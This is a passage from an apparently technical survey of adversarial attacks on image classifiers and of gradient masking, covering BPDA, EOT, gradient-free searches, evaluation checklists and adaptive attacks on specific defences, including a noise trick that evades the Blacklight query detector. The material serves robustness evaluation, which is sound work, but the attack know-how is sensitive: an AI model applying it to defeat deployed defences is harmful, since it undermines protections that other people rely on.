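In the same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016) showed in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that distilled networks still have adversarial images. On their MNIST networks, the absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average without distillation and 482 with it. They adapted the saliency-map attack by dividing the logits by T again before taking gradients and by simplifying its rule for choosing pixels. The adapted attack reached a chosen target class on 96.4% of images, changing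 about 36 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, it succeeded on 86% of images with about 45 changed pixels. Carlini and Wagner had tuned the changes to distilled networks, so the difference does not show that distillation makes a network easier to attack.

Saturation does not explain every failure. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* examines a version of the saliency-map attack that uses the logits directly, so its gradients do not vanish. It still fails because it gives equal weight to changes in all logits, even those of classes so unlikely that the change has no effect on the probabilities. Distillation makes these misleading changes about 100 times larger. FGSM also kept failing after the logits were divided by the distillation temperature T, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

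Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, which uses the logit difference, succeeded on every image. Brendel and colleagues later tested the Boundary Attack on distilled networks, where FGSM failed. It found perturbations of "fairly similar" size with and without distillation. The table gives L2 sizes, which for the Boundary Attack are converted from the published median squared change per pixel value.

| Attack and dataset | Ordinary network | Distilled network | Increase |
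|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, random targets, MNIST | 1.76 | 2.2 | 25% |
| Carlini and Wagner, random targets, CIFAR-10 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 82% |
| Boundary Attack, untargeted, MNIST | 1.68 | 1.81 | 8% |
| Boundary Attack, untargeted, CIFAR-10 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 52% |

Both papers conclude that distillation adds little or no robustness. On CIFAR-10, however, both attacks needed noticeably larger perturbations after distillation. The increase may be a real benefit of distillation or may come from differences between training runs. Either way, it is small in absolute terms, since a perturbation of 0.20 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by less than one grey level.

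### Nine defences from one conference

To see how common the problem was, Athalye and colleagues then examined the nine papers at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the methods relied on masked gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, within the original papers' budgets.

| Method | Dataset | Main source of masking | Accuracy under the new attack |
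|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | discrete code for each pixel | 0% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | non-differentiable steps, some of them random | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | shattered gradients | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | random removal of neurons | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | random changes to the image | 0% |
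| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | long computation | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | long computation | 55% |

Local intrinsic dimensionality is an odd fit among the seven. It was proposed as a way to detect adversarial images, not as a defence. Athalye and colleagues defeated it with high-confidence adversarial images made for the undefended classifier. Their result shows that the detector is weak but is little evidence about its gradients.

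The remaining two methods train on attacked images, and Athalye and colleagues could not lower the robustness claimed for either. Mądry and colleagues used one of them to train their CIFAR-10 network, which has 47% robust accuracy.

Masking can even undo the benefit of training on attacked images. Thermometer encoding combined with this training had a reported robust accuracy of 80%. The new attack reduced this to 30%, well below the figure for the same kind of training without the encoding. The encoding had weakened the attack used in training, so the network never learned to resist a strong one.

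### Substitute gradients for steps without a derivative

Suppose a defence rounds a pixel to the nearest tenth and passes the result u to a classifier with a margin of 3u − 1.4. For a clean value of 0.58, u is 0.6 and the margin is 0.4. A slightly different pixel value gives the same u, so the gradient of the margin with respect to the pixel is zero.

Athalye and colleagues developed Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which runs the real defence on the forward pass but replaces the step that masks the gradient with a smooth approximation on the backward pass. If the step changes the image only slightly, the simplest approximation is the identity function, which leaves the image unchanged. The attack then uses the classifier's gradient at the rounded image as the gradient at the original one. In the example, that gradient is 3, so the attack lowers the pixel. With a step size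 of 0.04, the pixel goes to 0.54, 0.50, 0.46 and 0.42. The margin is 0.1 after each of the first three steps and −0.2 after the fourth, when u drops to 0.4. Two of the four steps leave the margin unchanged, which is one reason attacks of this kind often need more iterations.

Thermometer encoding needs a different substitute because its output looks nothing like its input. With ten levels, it turns a pixel value of 0.66 into 1111110000, where each 1 marks a threshold below the value. Athalye and colleagues replaced each entry with the distance from the pixel value to the threshold, or zero if the value is below the threshold. They state that rounding this distance down gives back the code, but it should be rounded up. For a value of 0.66 and a threshold of 0.1, the distance is 0.56, which rounds down to 0 when the entry should be 1. The mistake does not affect the attack, which uses the real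 encoding on the forward pass. An earlier attack had left the encoded network with 50% accuracy at a budget of 0.031, and the new one reduced accuracy to 1% at about half that budget.

The substitute should be used only on the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used it on both passes, the attack was completely ineffective against PixelDefend and many times less effective against thermometer encoding. With the substitute on both passes, the attack optimises against a model without the real defence, so its perturbations may not work once the defence is restored.

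Some recent defences have a substitute gradient built in. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) proposes an extra module that classifies an image by the L2 distance between its features and a prototype for each class. The prototypes combine long-term averages over the dataset with averages over the current batch. The batch averages depend on the classes that an ordinary classifier predicts. Selecting the highest logit has no useful derivative, so the module uses a straight-through layer, which makes the hard choice on the forward pass and treats it as smooth on the backward pass. The backward pass therefore returns a gradient that differs from the gradient of the function the model computes. A small change to the image can also flip a predicted class and shift the prototypes abruptly.

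Wang warns that standard attacks would give a false sense of security here, and instead proposes attacking several stand-in models, including the ordinary classifier, with AutoAttack. By this test, the module made several networks trained on attacked images more robust. The result depends on how closely the stand-ins resemble the complete model, because the test misses any adversarial image that fools only the complete model.

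### Averaging over randomness

An attacker facing a randomised defence wants a perturbation that works for most of the defence's random draws, so the natural objective is the average loss over those draws. The gradient of this average loss is the average of the gradients for individual draws. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) estimates it at every step from a sample of draws.

A small sample can be enough. Suppose one entry of the average gradient is 0.1 and randomness adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. A single draw gives the wrong sign 37% of the time, an average over ten draws 15% of the time, and an average over 100 almost never, though using 100 draws instead of one takes 100 times as much computation per step.

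Athalye and colleagues attacked stochastic activation pruning, a defense that switches off neurons at random, by averaging gradients over ten random draws. Its designers had tested it only with single-step attacks. Accuracy fell to 0% at a perturbation budget of 0.031, and it was below 10% even when an attack counted as successful only if the network misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

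The random resizing and padding defense resizes each image to one of 32 sizes and places it at a random position in a larger frame, which gives 12,528 possible combinations. Its designers tested an attack on a small fixed set of these combinations, and the classifier kept 32.8% accuracy. They considered an attack on many more combinations computationally impossible. However, expectation over transformation (EOT) does not have to try every combination, because it can estimate the average gradient from a new random sample at each step. EOT reduced accuracy to 0% and made the classifier assign every image to the attacker's chosen class.

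Averaging gradients does not help if every sampled gradient is zero. *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* (2022) discusses this problem in random networks whose softmax output is exactly 1, and tests an attack on the averaged logits instead. On Fashion-MNIST, this improved the attack on one type of network but not on a Bayesian network. Logits are the wrong quantity to average for a Bayesian network because the model defines its output as an average of probabilities. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that masked gradients are often the main source of robustness in random defences, and that the usual warning signs miss some cases.

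### Defences that clean the image first

Purification defences try to remove a perturbation before classification. PixelDefend uses a generative model, which has learned what typical images look like, to replace the input with a more probable image nearby. Its designers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and considered an attack on the whole system impractical, because the gradient would have to pass through a very long computation. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to avoid this and reduced accuracy to 9%. Combining PixelDefend with a network trained on attacked images was no more robust than using that network alone.

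Defense-GAN replaces the input with the closest image that a generator can produce. The attack on it began with reparameterisation, in which the attacker writes the image as the output h(z) of a differentiable function h and changes z instead of changing the image directly. If the defence leaves every such image unchanged, the attacker needs gradients only through h and the classifier, not through the search for the closest image. Athalye and colleagues used the generator as h and found images that were close to the originals but that the classifier got wrong.

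These images would defeat Defense-GAN if it found the closest image exactly. Its gradient descent search finds only an approximation, so it altered the adversarial images and the attack failed. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded on only 45% of images. The 55% accuracy therefore depends on an imperfect search, and a better attack might lower it further.

Purifiers built on diffusion models, which remove noise from an image in many small steps, usually combine a long computation with randomness, so an attack has to handle both.

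### Search without gradients

An attacker can also ignore the model's gradients. The Boundary Attack uses predicted classes instead, and Square Attack uses scores. SPSA estimates a gradient from scores. It moves every pixel of the original image a small distance h in a random direction, separately moves each the same distance in the opposite direction, and compares the scores of the two resulting images.

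The estimated slope depends on the distance h. In the rounding example, at a pixel value of 0.50, moving by 0.02 either way changes nothing, so the estimated slope is zero. Moving by 0.1 gives margins of 0.4 and −0.2, so the estimated slope is 0.6/0.2 = 3, which is the slope of the classifier behind the rounding.

In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) used SPSA to find gradient masking in random feature classifiers, which were not designed to hide their gradients. These classifiers approximate kernel machines, which classify an image by its similarity to the training images. They use a sum of random waves, which takes less computation. When they approximated the Laplace kernel, a common measure of similarity, SPSA lowered their robust accuracy substantially further than white-box attacks did. In principle, white-box attacks should do at least as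 well, since they have more information. Yadav and colleagues found no such masking in kernel machines themselves, or in random feature classifiers for the smoother Gaussian kernel.

They attribute the masking to the frequencies of the waves. For the Laplace kernel, these follow a Cauchy distribution, in which about one draw in 157 is more than 100 times the typical scale. A fast wave can dominate the gradient even if it hardly affects the score. For example, a wave of height 1 and frequency 1 has a slope of at most 1, while a wave of height 0.01 and frequency 1,000 has a slope of up to 10 that changes sign at intervals of less than one grey level. The fast wave would have little effect on SPSA with h = 0.05, because it could add at most 0.2 to the estimated slope.

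This explanation is plausible, but the experiments did not separate it from other possible causes. All the white-box attacks used cross-entropy, so saturation may have contributed in some models. Saturation is a less likely cause in the models that Yadav and colleagues trained with a squared loss, which discourages very large scores, and they found masking in those models too.

### Does it help to follow the boundary?

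Brendel and colleagues presented the Brendel–Bethge attack in 2019 as more reliable under gradient masking than other gradient attacks. They argue that it stays near the decision boundary, where gradients are most likely to be reliable. It should therefore succeed when attacks that pass through regions far from the boundary, such as Carlini and Wagner's, get stuck.

The softmax cannot be saturated at the decision boundary, because two classes tie there and neither has a probability above 0.5. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, the average gradient of a loss that uses the softmax output was about 500,000 times larger at the closest adversarial image (2⁻¹) than around the clean image (2⁻²⁰).

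Changing the loss helps against saturation as much as moving the attack to the boundary. The Brendel–Bethge attack follows the difference between two log-probabilities, which equals the difference between the two logits, and the gradient of this difference does not vanish even at the clean image.

Shattered gradients are no more useful to an attack at the boundary than elsewhere. In the rounding example, the prediction changes at a pixel value of 0.45, where the margin jumps from 0.1 to −0.2 without passing through zero. The gradient is zero on both sides. A binary search would find the jump, but in an image with thousands of pixels the attack would have no plane to follow from there. Brendel and colleagues assume that a differentiable function defines the boundary, and rounding violates this assumption. BPDA could supply a substitute gradient, but it would do the same for an attack that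 starts at the clean image.

Randomised defences blur the decision boundary, because the classifier can label the same image correctly on one run and incorrectly on another. An attack therefore has to average over repeated runs near the boundary as much as elsewhere.

The attack also needs accurate gradients to stay near the boundary, since it uses them to predict where the boundary continues. If the gradients are wrong or the boundary curves sharply, a step can end far from the boundary.

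Even with good gradients, an attack's success depends on where it starts. In the earlier example, attacks from the clean image never changed b, and starting from a misclassified image helped. That benefit comes from the starting point rather than from following the boundary, and FMN can also start from a misclassified image. A poor starting image can lead the attack to a distant part of the boundary.

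Only two models in the 2019 experiments had defences that others had already broken. One was a distilled MNIST network with a claimed accuracy of 99.06% when an attacker changes up to 112 pixels, but later attacks had lowered this to 3.6%. The second used logit pairing and had a claimed accuracy of 27.9% at an L∞ budget of 16/255, which later attacks had lowered to 0.6%.

On the distilled network, the Brendel–Bethge attack and DDN both found perturbations with a median L2 size of 1.07. In the targeted test, the medians were 2.05 for Brendel–Bethge and 2.09 for DDN. DDN starts at the clean image and uses cross-entropy, so it should have failed if the gradients there had been zero. PGD, which also uses cross-entropy, came within one percentage point of the Brendel–Bethge attack in L∞. The network as tested evidently had usable gradients for most images, so these results cannot show whether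 following the boundary helps when gradients vanish.

In the untargeted L∞ test on the logit-pairing model, the Brendel–Bethge attack left 10.8 percentage points fewer images correctly classified than the next-best attack. But its lead on the undefended ResNet-50 was larger, at 13.2 points, so the attack can gain this much without any defence that masks gradients.

Results on the L∞-trained MNIST network support the argument better. In L2, the Brendel–Bethge attack had its clearest lead on this network, and FAB, which also uses planes near the boundary, did far better than PGD. However, the attacks also differed in their losses and starting points, and FAB did worse than PGD on this network in L∞.

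"More reliable" is therefore a reasonable claim for some models, but it does not mean immune. In 2017, Brendel and colleagues called decision-based attacks "immune" to defences like distillation. This is true of the Boundary Attack in the narrow sense that it never uses a gradient, but the attack can still go wrong on a random classifier. If the classifier errs on 1% of queries for images that it normally gets right, the attack will accept about one in 100 such images as a success and continue from a point that is not really adversarial. Requiring ten errors in ten queries, as Athalye and colleagues did in their strictest tests, would largely prevent this, but it could make an already slow attack up to ten times slower.

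## Telling hidden gradients from real robustness

An attack can fail because the model is robust, but also because the gradients are misleading, the run was too short or the code contains a mistake. Evaluators check for these faults in several ways.

### Four checks and their exceptions

Athalye and colleagues published a list of warning signs that testers now use as a checklist. Gomes applied several of them to 25 CIFAR-10 models. The table shows the percentage of images that six of these models still classified correctly. The budget is 8/255 in every column except the one without a budget. Gradient clipping here means limiting the size of weight updates during training. Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter are published training methods.

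| Model | FGSM | PGD, 25 steps | PGD without a budget | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, normal training | 43.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Trained on PGD images, 8/255 | 35.0 | 29.5 | 0.0 | 39.0 | 27.5 |
| Trained on FGSM images, 16/255 | 77.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient clipping | 54.0 | 11.5 | 0.0 | 41.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 76.0 | 73.5 | 4.0 | 73.0 | 39.0 |
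| Feature Scatter | 71.5 | 67.5 | 0.0 | 67.0 | 39.0 |

The SPSA figures are all whole numbers, which suggests about 100 test images, and the others are multiples of 0.5, which suggests about 200. With so few images, differences of a few points may be due to chance.

Accuracy should reach zero at a large enough budget, because an attacker without a limit can replace the image with a picture of another class. Setting every pixel to mid-grey, the justification Gomes gives for this check, is not quite enough, because the classifier would still be correct on images of whichever class it assigns to the grey image. Of the six models that Gomes identifies as masking their gradients, only Adversarial Interpolation fails this check. Feature Scatter passes it, although PGD overstates its robust accuracy by at least 28.5 points. An attack without a budget can move far beyond the region where the gradients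 are misleading, so its success is not evidence about small perturbations.

A larger budget should never raise accuracy, because the larger norm ball contains the smaller one. The network trained on FGSM images fails this check. Its accuracy rose from 71.0% on clean images to 77.0% under FGSM at 8/255 and 88.5% at 16/255.

Running an attack for more steps should not weaken it, provided it keeps its best result and nothing else changes. Auto-PGD can break the second condition because it spaces its checkpoints according to the total number of iterations, so a long run doesn't just continue a short one. An attack can also pass this check when the extra steps achieve nothing. In the earlier example with the margin 0.3 + 20(a − 0.1)² − 10b², suppose the L∞ budget is 0.2 and PGD starts at the clean image with a step size of 0.05. After two steps it reaches (0.1, 0), where the gradient is zero and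 the margin is 0.3. It stays there however many more steps it takes, although the perturbation (0.1, 0.18) is within the budget and causes an error.

Iterative attacks should beat single-step ones, because they can correct their direction as the gradient changes. If FGSM is stronger than PGD, there may be a problem with PGD's settings or with the gradients. Gomes adds that it is also suspicious if PGD is much stronger than FGSM, because this means that the gradient at the clean image is a poor guide. But judging by the size of the gap would make an undefended network look more suspicious than either of two published defences. The gap between FGSM and AutoAttack is 43 points for the undefended ResNet-18, 37 for Adversarial Interpolation and 32.5 for Feature Scatter.

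White-box attacks should beat transfer and gradient-free attacks because they have more information, so if they do worse, the model's gradients may be hidden. The model with gradient clipping passes this check easily, with 11.5% accuracy under PGD and 41.0% under SPSA, but AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to zero. On Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter, accuracy under PGD is within half a point of accuracy under SPSA, and both attacks fail to find adversarial images that exist for more than a quarter of the test set. The check can also raise a false alarm, as on a network trained on PGD images with a budget of 16/255, where accuracy was 36.0% under SPSA and 38.0% under PGD, a difference well within chance for so few images.

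A failed check is a good reason to look for a better attack, but it does not identify the cause, and a passed check removes one reason to doubt that the robustness is real.

### Indicators of Attack Failure

The checklist compares accuracies over a whole test set. *Indicators of Attack Failure*, in its expanded 2022 version, instead examines individual attack runs and links each symptom to a repair. It defines six indicators:

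| Indicator | What it detects | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | the gradient is zero or missing | a different loss or a substitute gradient |
| Unstable predictions | the loss varies strongly between nearby points or repeated queries | averaging over samples |
| Silent success | the run passed through an adversarial image but returned another point | returning the best point |
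| Incomplete optimisation | the loss was still improving at the end | more steps or a better step size |
| Transfer failure | the attack fools the model it optimised against but not the full defence | attacking the full defence |
| Unconstrained failure | the attack fails even without a budget | a different loss or substitute gradient |

The silent-success indicator detects a simple programming error, in which the code tests only the last image of an attack. If the attack crosses the boundary at step 12, steps back at step 13 and stops, the code records a failure even though step 12 succeeded. The fourth indicator is the check for incomplete runs described with PGD.

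The tests included defensive distillation, an ensemble trained to make diverse predictions, a detector-based defence and k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer. Earlier attacks had already broken all four. The indicators pointed to different faults, and repairing the attacks lowered robust accuracy well below the original claims. For distillation, the main repair was computing the loss from the logits. These cases show that the indicators can explain known failures. They are weaker evidence about new defences, because a run can converge smoothly, with stable non-zero gradients, and still miss the worst-case point.

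### Measuring how informative the gradients are

Gomes wanted a number for the extent of masking, like the gap between training and test accuracy that reveals overfitting. The study proposes five measures, each averaged over the test images:

- **Gradient norm:** the L2 length of the loss gradient at the clean image.
- **FGSM–PGD similarity:** the cosine of the angle between the perturbations that FGSM and a ten-step PGD produce.
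- **Linearisation error:** the relative error of a linear prediction of the logit at a perturbed image.
- **PGD collinearity:** the average cosine between PGD's perturbations at successive steps.
- **Robustness information:** the cosine between the logit-gap gradients at the clean image and at the boundary point that DeepFool finds.

FGSM–PGD similarity and PGD collinearity followed the gap between FGSM and AutoAttack most closely. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, FGSM–PGD similarity was 0.72 for the network trained on PGD images at the same budget and between 0.65 and 0.77 for nine published defences without signs of masking. It was 0.48 for Feature Scatter, 0.45 for Adversarial Interpolation, 0.12 for gradient clipping and 0.07 for the network trained on FGSM images at 16/255.

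Robustness information did worst, giving that last network a score of 0.79, higher than it gave most of the unmasked published defences. Gomes suggests this is because the measure depends on how well DeepFool works, and because the boundary of a robust model is farther away, so the gradient has more room to change.

The similarity measure is a weaker test for masked gradients than its correlations suggest. The normally trained ResNet-18 scored 0.06, about the same as the worst masked model, although PGD breaks it completely. A low score therefore shows that the gradient changes quickly near the image, not that iterative attacks can't use it. It is a sign of masking only in a model that withstands PGD. The evaluation is also somewhat circular, because if FGSM and PGD choose different directions on a network, FGSM is likely to do much worse than stronger attacks there.

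A high score doesn't prove that the gradients are useful either. In the example where PGD stops at (0.1, 0), FGSM moves to (0.2, 0). The two perturbations point the same way, so their similarity is 1. PGD's collinearity is also 1, but both attacks miss the same adversarial image.

Gomes acknowledges that the values depend on the architecture, so an evaluator first needs a robust reference model of the same type. The study covers only ResNet-18 and WideResNet-28 on CIFAR-10, and its measures are based on intuition and experiment rather than theory. In Durgule's experiment, a related measure, the similarity of successive gradients, differed greatly between two models with nearly equal robust accuracy, which is another reason for caution.

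### Cross-checks without gradients

Gradient-free attacks avoid the problem of hidden gradients but need many more queries. Gomes ran SPSA for 15 iterations with 256 samples each, or 3,840 samples per image. If each sample is a pair of images, that takes 7,680 forward passes. By default, AutoAttack allows Square Attack up to 5,000 queries per image, about half of the total that AutoAttack uses on an image it fails to break.

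Recent decision-based attacks need far fewer queries than the Boundary Attack. Many search for an L∞ perturbation that changes every pixel value by the same amount, so they only have to find the sign of each change. RayS flips the signs in a large block of pixels, measures the distance to the boundary in the new direction by binary search, and keeps the flip if the boundary is closer. It then repeats this with smaller and smaller blocks. ADBA saves queries by comparing two candidate directions at the same perturbation size, without measuring either distance exactly.

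Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) developed a further version, DPAttack, in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*. It derives its starting signs from the spatial frequencies of the clean image and flips groups of pixels that follow this pattern. The table shows the share of 200 ImageNet photographs on which each attack fooled an undefended ResNet-50. The L∞ budget was 0.05, or nearly 13 grey levels, which is more than three times the usual ImageNet budget.

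| Attack | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSJA | 15.0% | 20.5% | 21.0% |
| TtBA | 7.5% | 32.5% | 67.5% |
| RayS | 25.0% | 89.5% | 100% |
| ADBA | 49.5% | 93.5% | 100% |
| DPAttack | 66.0% | 97.5% | 100% |

An evaluator who relied on HSJA, which estimates the direction of the boundary from random samples, would have measured 79% robust accuracy for this undefended network after 5,000 queries, when the true figure is zero. On a CIFAR-10 network trained on attacked images, the success rate after 1,000 queries ranged from 1.5% to 22.5% depending on the attack. An evaluator can't tell from these results alone how much of that network's remaining accuracy is real.

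Theoretical results give little reassurance about such failures. Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, searches like RayS find directions close to the sign of the gradient. But FGSM uses that same direction and can fail where stronger attacks succeed.

If a gradient-free attack succeeds where all white-box attacks failed, this proves that the white-box attacks missed an adversarial example. A gradient-free failure is less conclusive, because the search may only have run out of queries or been poorly suited to the model.

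### Attacks designed for the defence

Designers who test against a fixed set of attacks can also end up with a model that makes those attacks fail by hiding its gradients, even if they never intended this. In an adaptive attack, the evaluator works out which part of the defence makes the standard attack fail, then changes the loss, the gradient or the starting point accordingly.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) designed adaptive attacks against 13 defences from leading machine-learning conferences and circumvented all of them, although most of the designers had already tried to test their defences adaptively. They concluded that no automatic procedure can replace an analysis of the particular defence. One of the 13, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest activations in a layer. A tiny change to the image can alter which activations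 are kept, so the gradient at one image is a poor guide to the loss at nearby images.

Blacklight protects an online model by looking for series of suspiciously similar queries, without changing the classifier's decision boundary. In 2026, Liu and colleagues tested it with up to 100 queries per image. It detected five existing decision-based attacks every time and a sixth in 95% of cases. It also detected the standard version of DPAttack in 76.5% of cases, which limited the attack's success to 24.5%. When the researchers added random noise to each trial direction so that successive queries no longer looked alike, the detection rate fell to 0% and the attack's success rose to 43%.

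A stronger standard attack is sometimes enough to correct a claim of robustness. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, retested CAS and CIFS, two modules from 2021 that suppress unreliable channels in a network. They used a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 trained on attacked images. Under PGD with 100 steps, its robust accuracy was 47.5% without either module, 48.9% with CAS and 49.5% with CIFS. Under AutoAttack, it was 43.4% with CAS and 43.7% with CIFS, both slightly below the 44.3% without either module. AutoAttack was not designed for these modules, so an adaptive attack might lower the figures further.

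Such work is still needed with the attack ensembles of July 2026. Scionis and colleagues state that their pool contains only white-box gradient attacks, so it does not faithfully evaluate defences with masked gradients or non-differentiable parts. Because the optimality score is relative to this pool, an ensemble can score close to 1 even on a defence that misleads all seven attacks. Scionis and colleagues note that the pool could include gradient-free attacks, since the method needs only a distance for each image, but the definition of a query would have to change.

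### A 2026 defence that passes the checks

Gonçalves and colleagues also propose a module called A3, which scales down a network's activations by amounts that depend on the image. They designed it to be differentiable to avoid masking gradients, and they report three checks in support. Accuracy under PGD falls as the number of steps rises from 1 to 200, and also as the budget grows from 2/255 to 64/255. Square Attack is weaker than the three white-box attacks in AutoAttack. They conclude from the first two results that A3 does not rely on masked gradients.

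Their other experiments are less conclusive. The table gives robust accuracy for the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 at a budget of 8/255. The logit-difference attack is a 30-step L∞ version of Carlini and Wagner's attack.

| Version | PGD, 100 steps | Logit difference | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without A3 | 47.5% | 48.2% | 44.3% |
| Trained with A3, module switched off for the test | 48.9% | 51.6% | 46.7% |
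| Trained and tested with A3 | 57.0% | 52.3% | 47.3% |

Switching the module on adds 8.1 points under PGD but only 0.7 under the logit-difference attack and 0.6 under AutoAttack, so most of the apparent benefit depends on the attack. Vanishing softmax gradients are an unlikely cause, because A3 makes the network less confident on average. Running PGD for more steps does not remove the cause, whatever it is, so the first check could not reveal it.

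The AutoAttack results still support a gain of about three points over the network without A3, mostly from the training. But Gonçalves and colleagues report no attack adapted to the module. A simple one would optimise the perturbation with the module switched off, then test the image with the module switched on. The module also chooses which channels to scale at random. If it still does so during testing, the attack should average over several draws.

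### A 2026 detector with an unusual response

*Fluently Lying* (Kang and Baek, 2026) draws on the same checks but studies object detectors rather than classifiers. One of its models, EMS-YOLO, is a spiking network, whose units send either a spike or nothing. This step has no useful derivative, so training relies on a substitute gradient. A ten-step PGD attack reduced the detector's accuracy score from 0.528 to 0.042, yet 71% of its detections remained, nearly all of them wrong. The other detectors lost most of their detections.

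A stronger attack, Auto-PGD with 100 steps, removed 89% of the detections but reduced the accuracy score by 89.4% instead of 92.0%. Kang and Baek acknowledge that this resembles gradient masking. They give three reasons for rejecting that explanation, but none is sufficient.

They first note that perturbations made on other models hardly affect EMS-YOLO. A successful transfer attack would have been evidence of masking, but this failure may only mean that the models differ too much. They also argue that an attack aimed at the spiking units' internal state affects EMS-YOLO but not the other models. That attack increased the relative loss of accuracy by only 2.4 points, to 94.4%. This suggests that the gradients carry some information, but doesn't show that they lead to the worst perturbation.

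The third argument is that longer attacks remove more detections. This is expected, because the attack minimises the detector's total confidence, not its accuracy. That objective also explains how accuracy can recover slightly while the attack gets better at lowering confidence. But the loss of detections under longer attacks weakens the claim that the surviving detections are a lasting property of this type of network. The gap between the percentage of accuracy lost and the percentage of detections lost shrinks from 63.0 points with ten PGD steps to 5.6 with 100, and to 0.4 with Auto-PGD. Short attacks that had not finished optimising could produce much the same pattern. Kang and Baek leave query-based attacks and the full AutoAttack to future work, and these would test the gradients better than the three arguments do.
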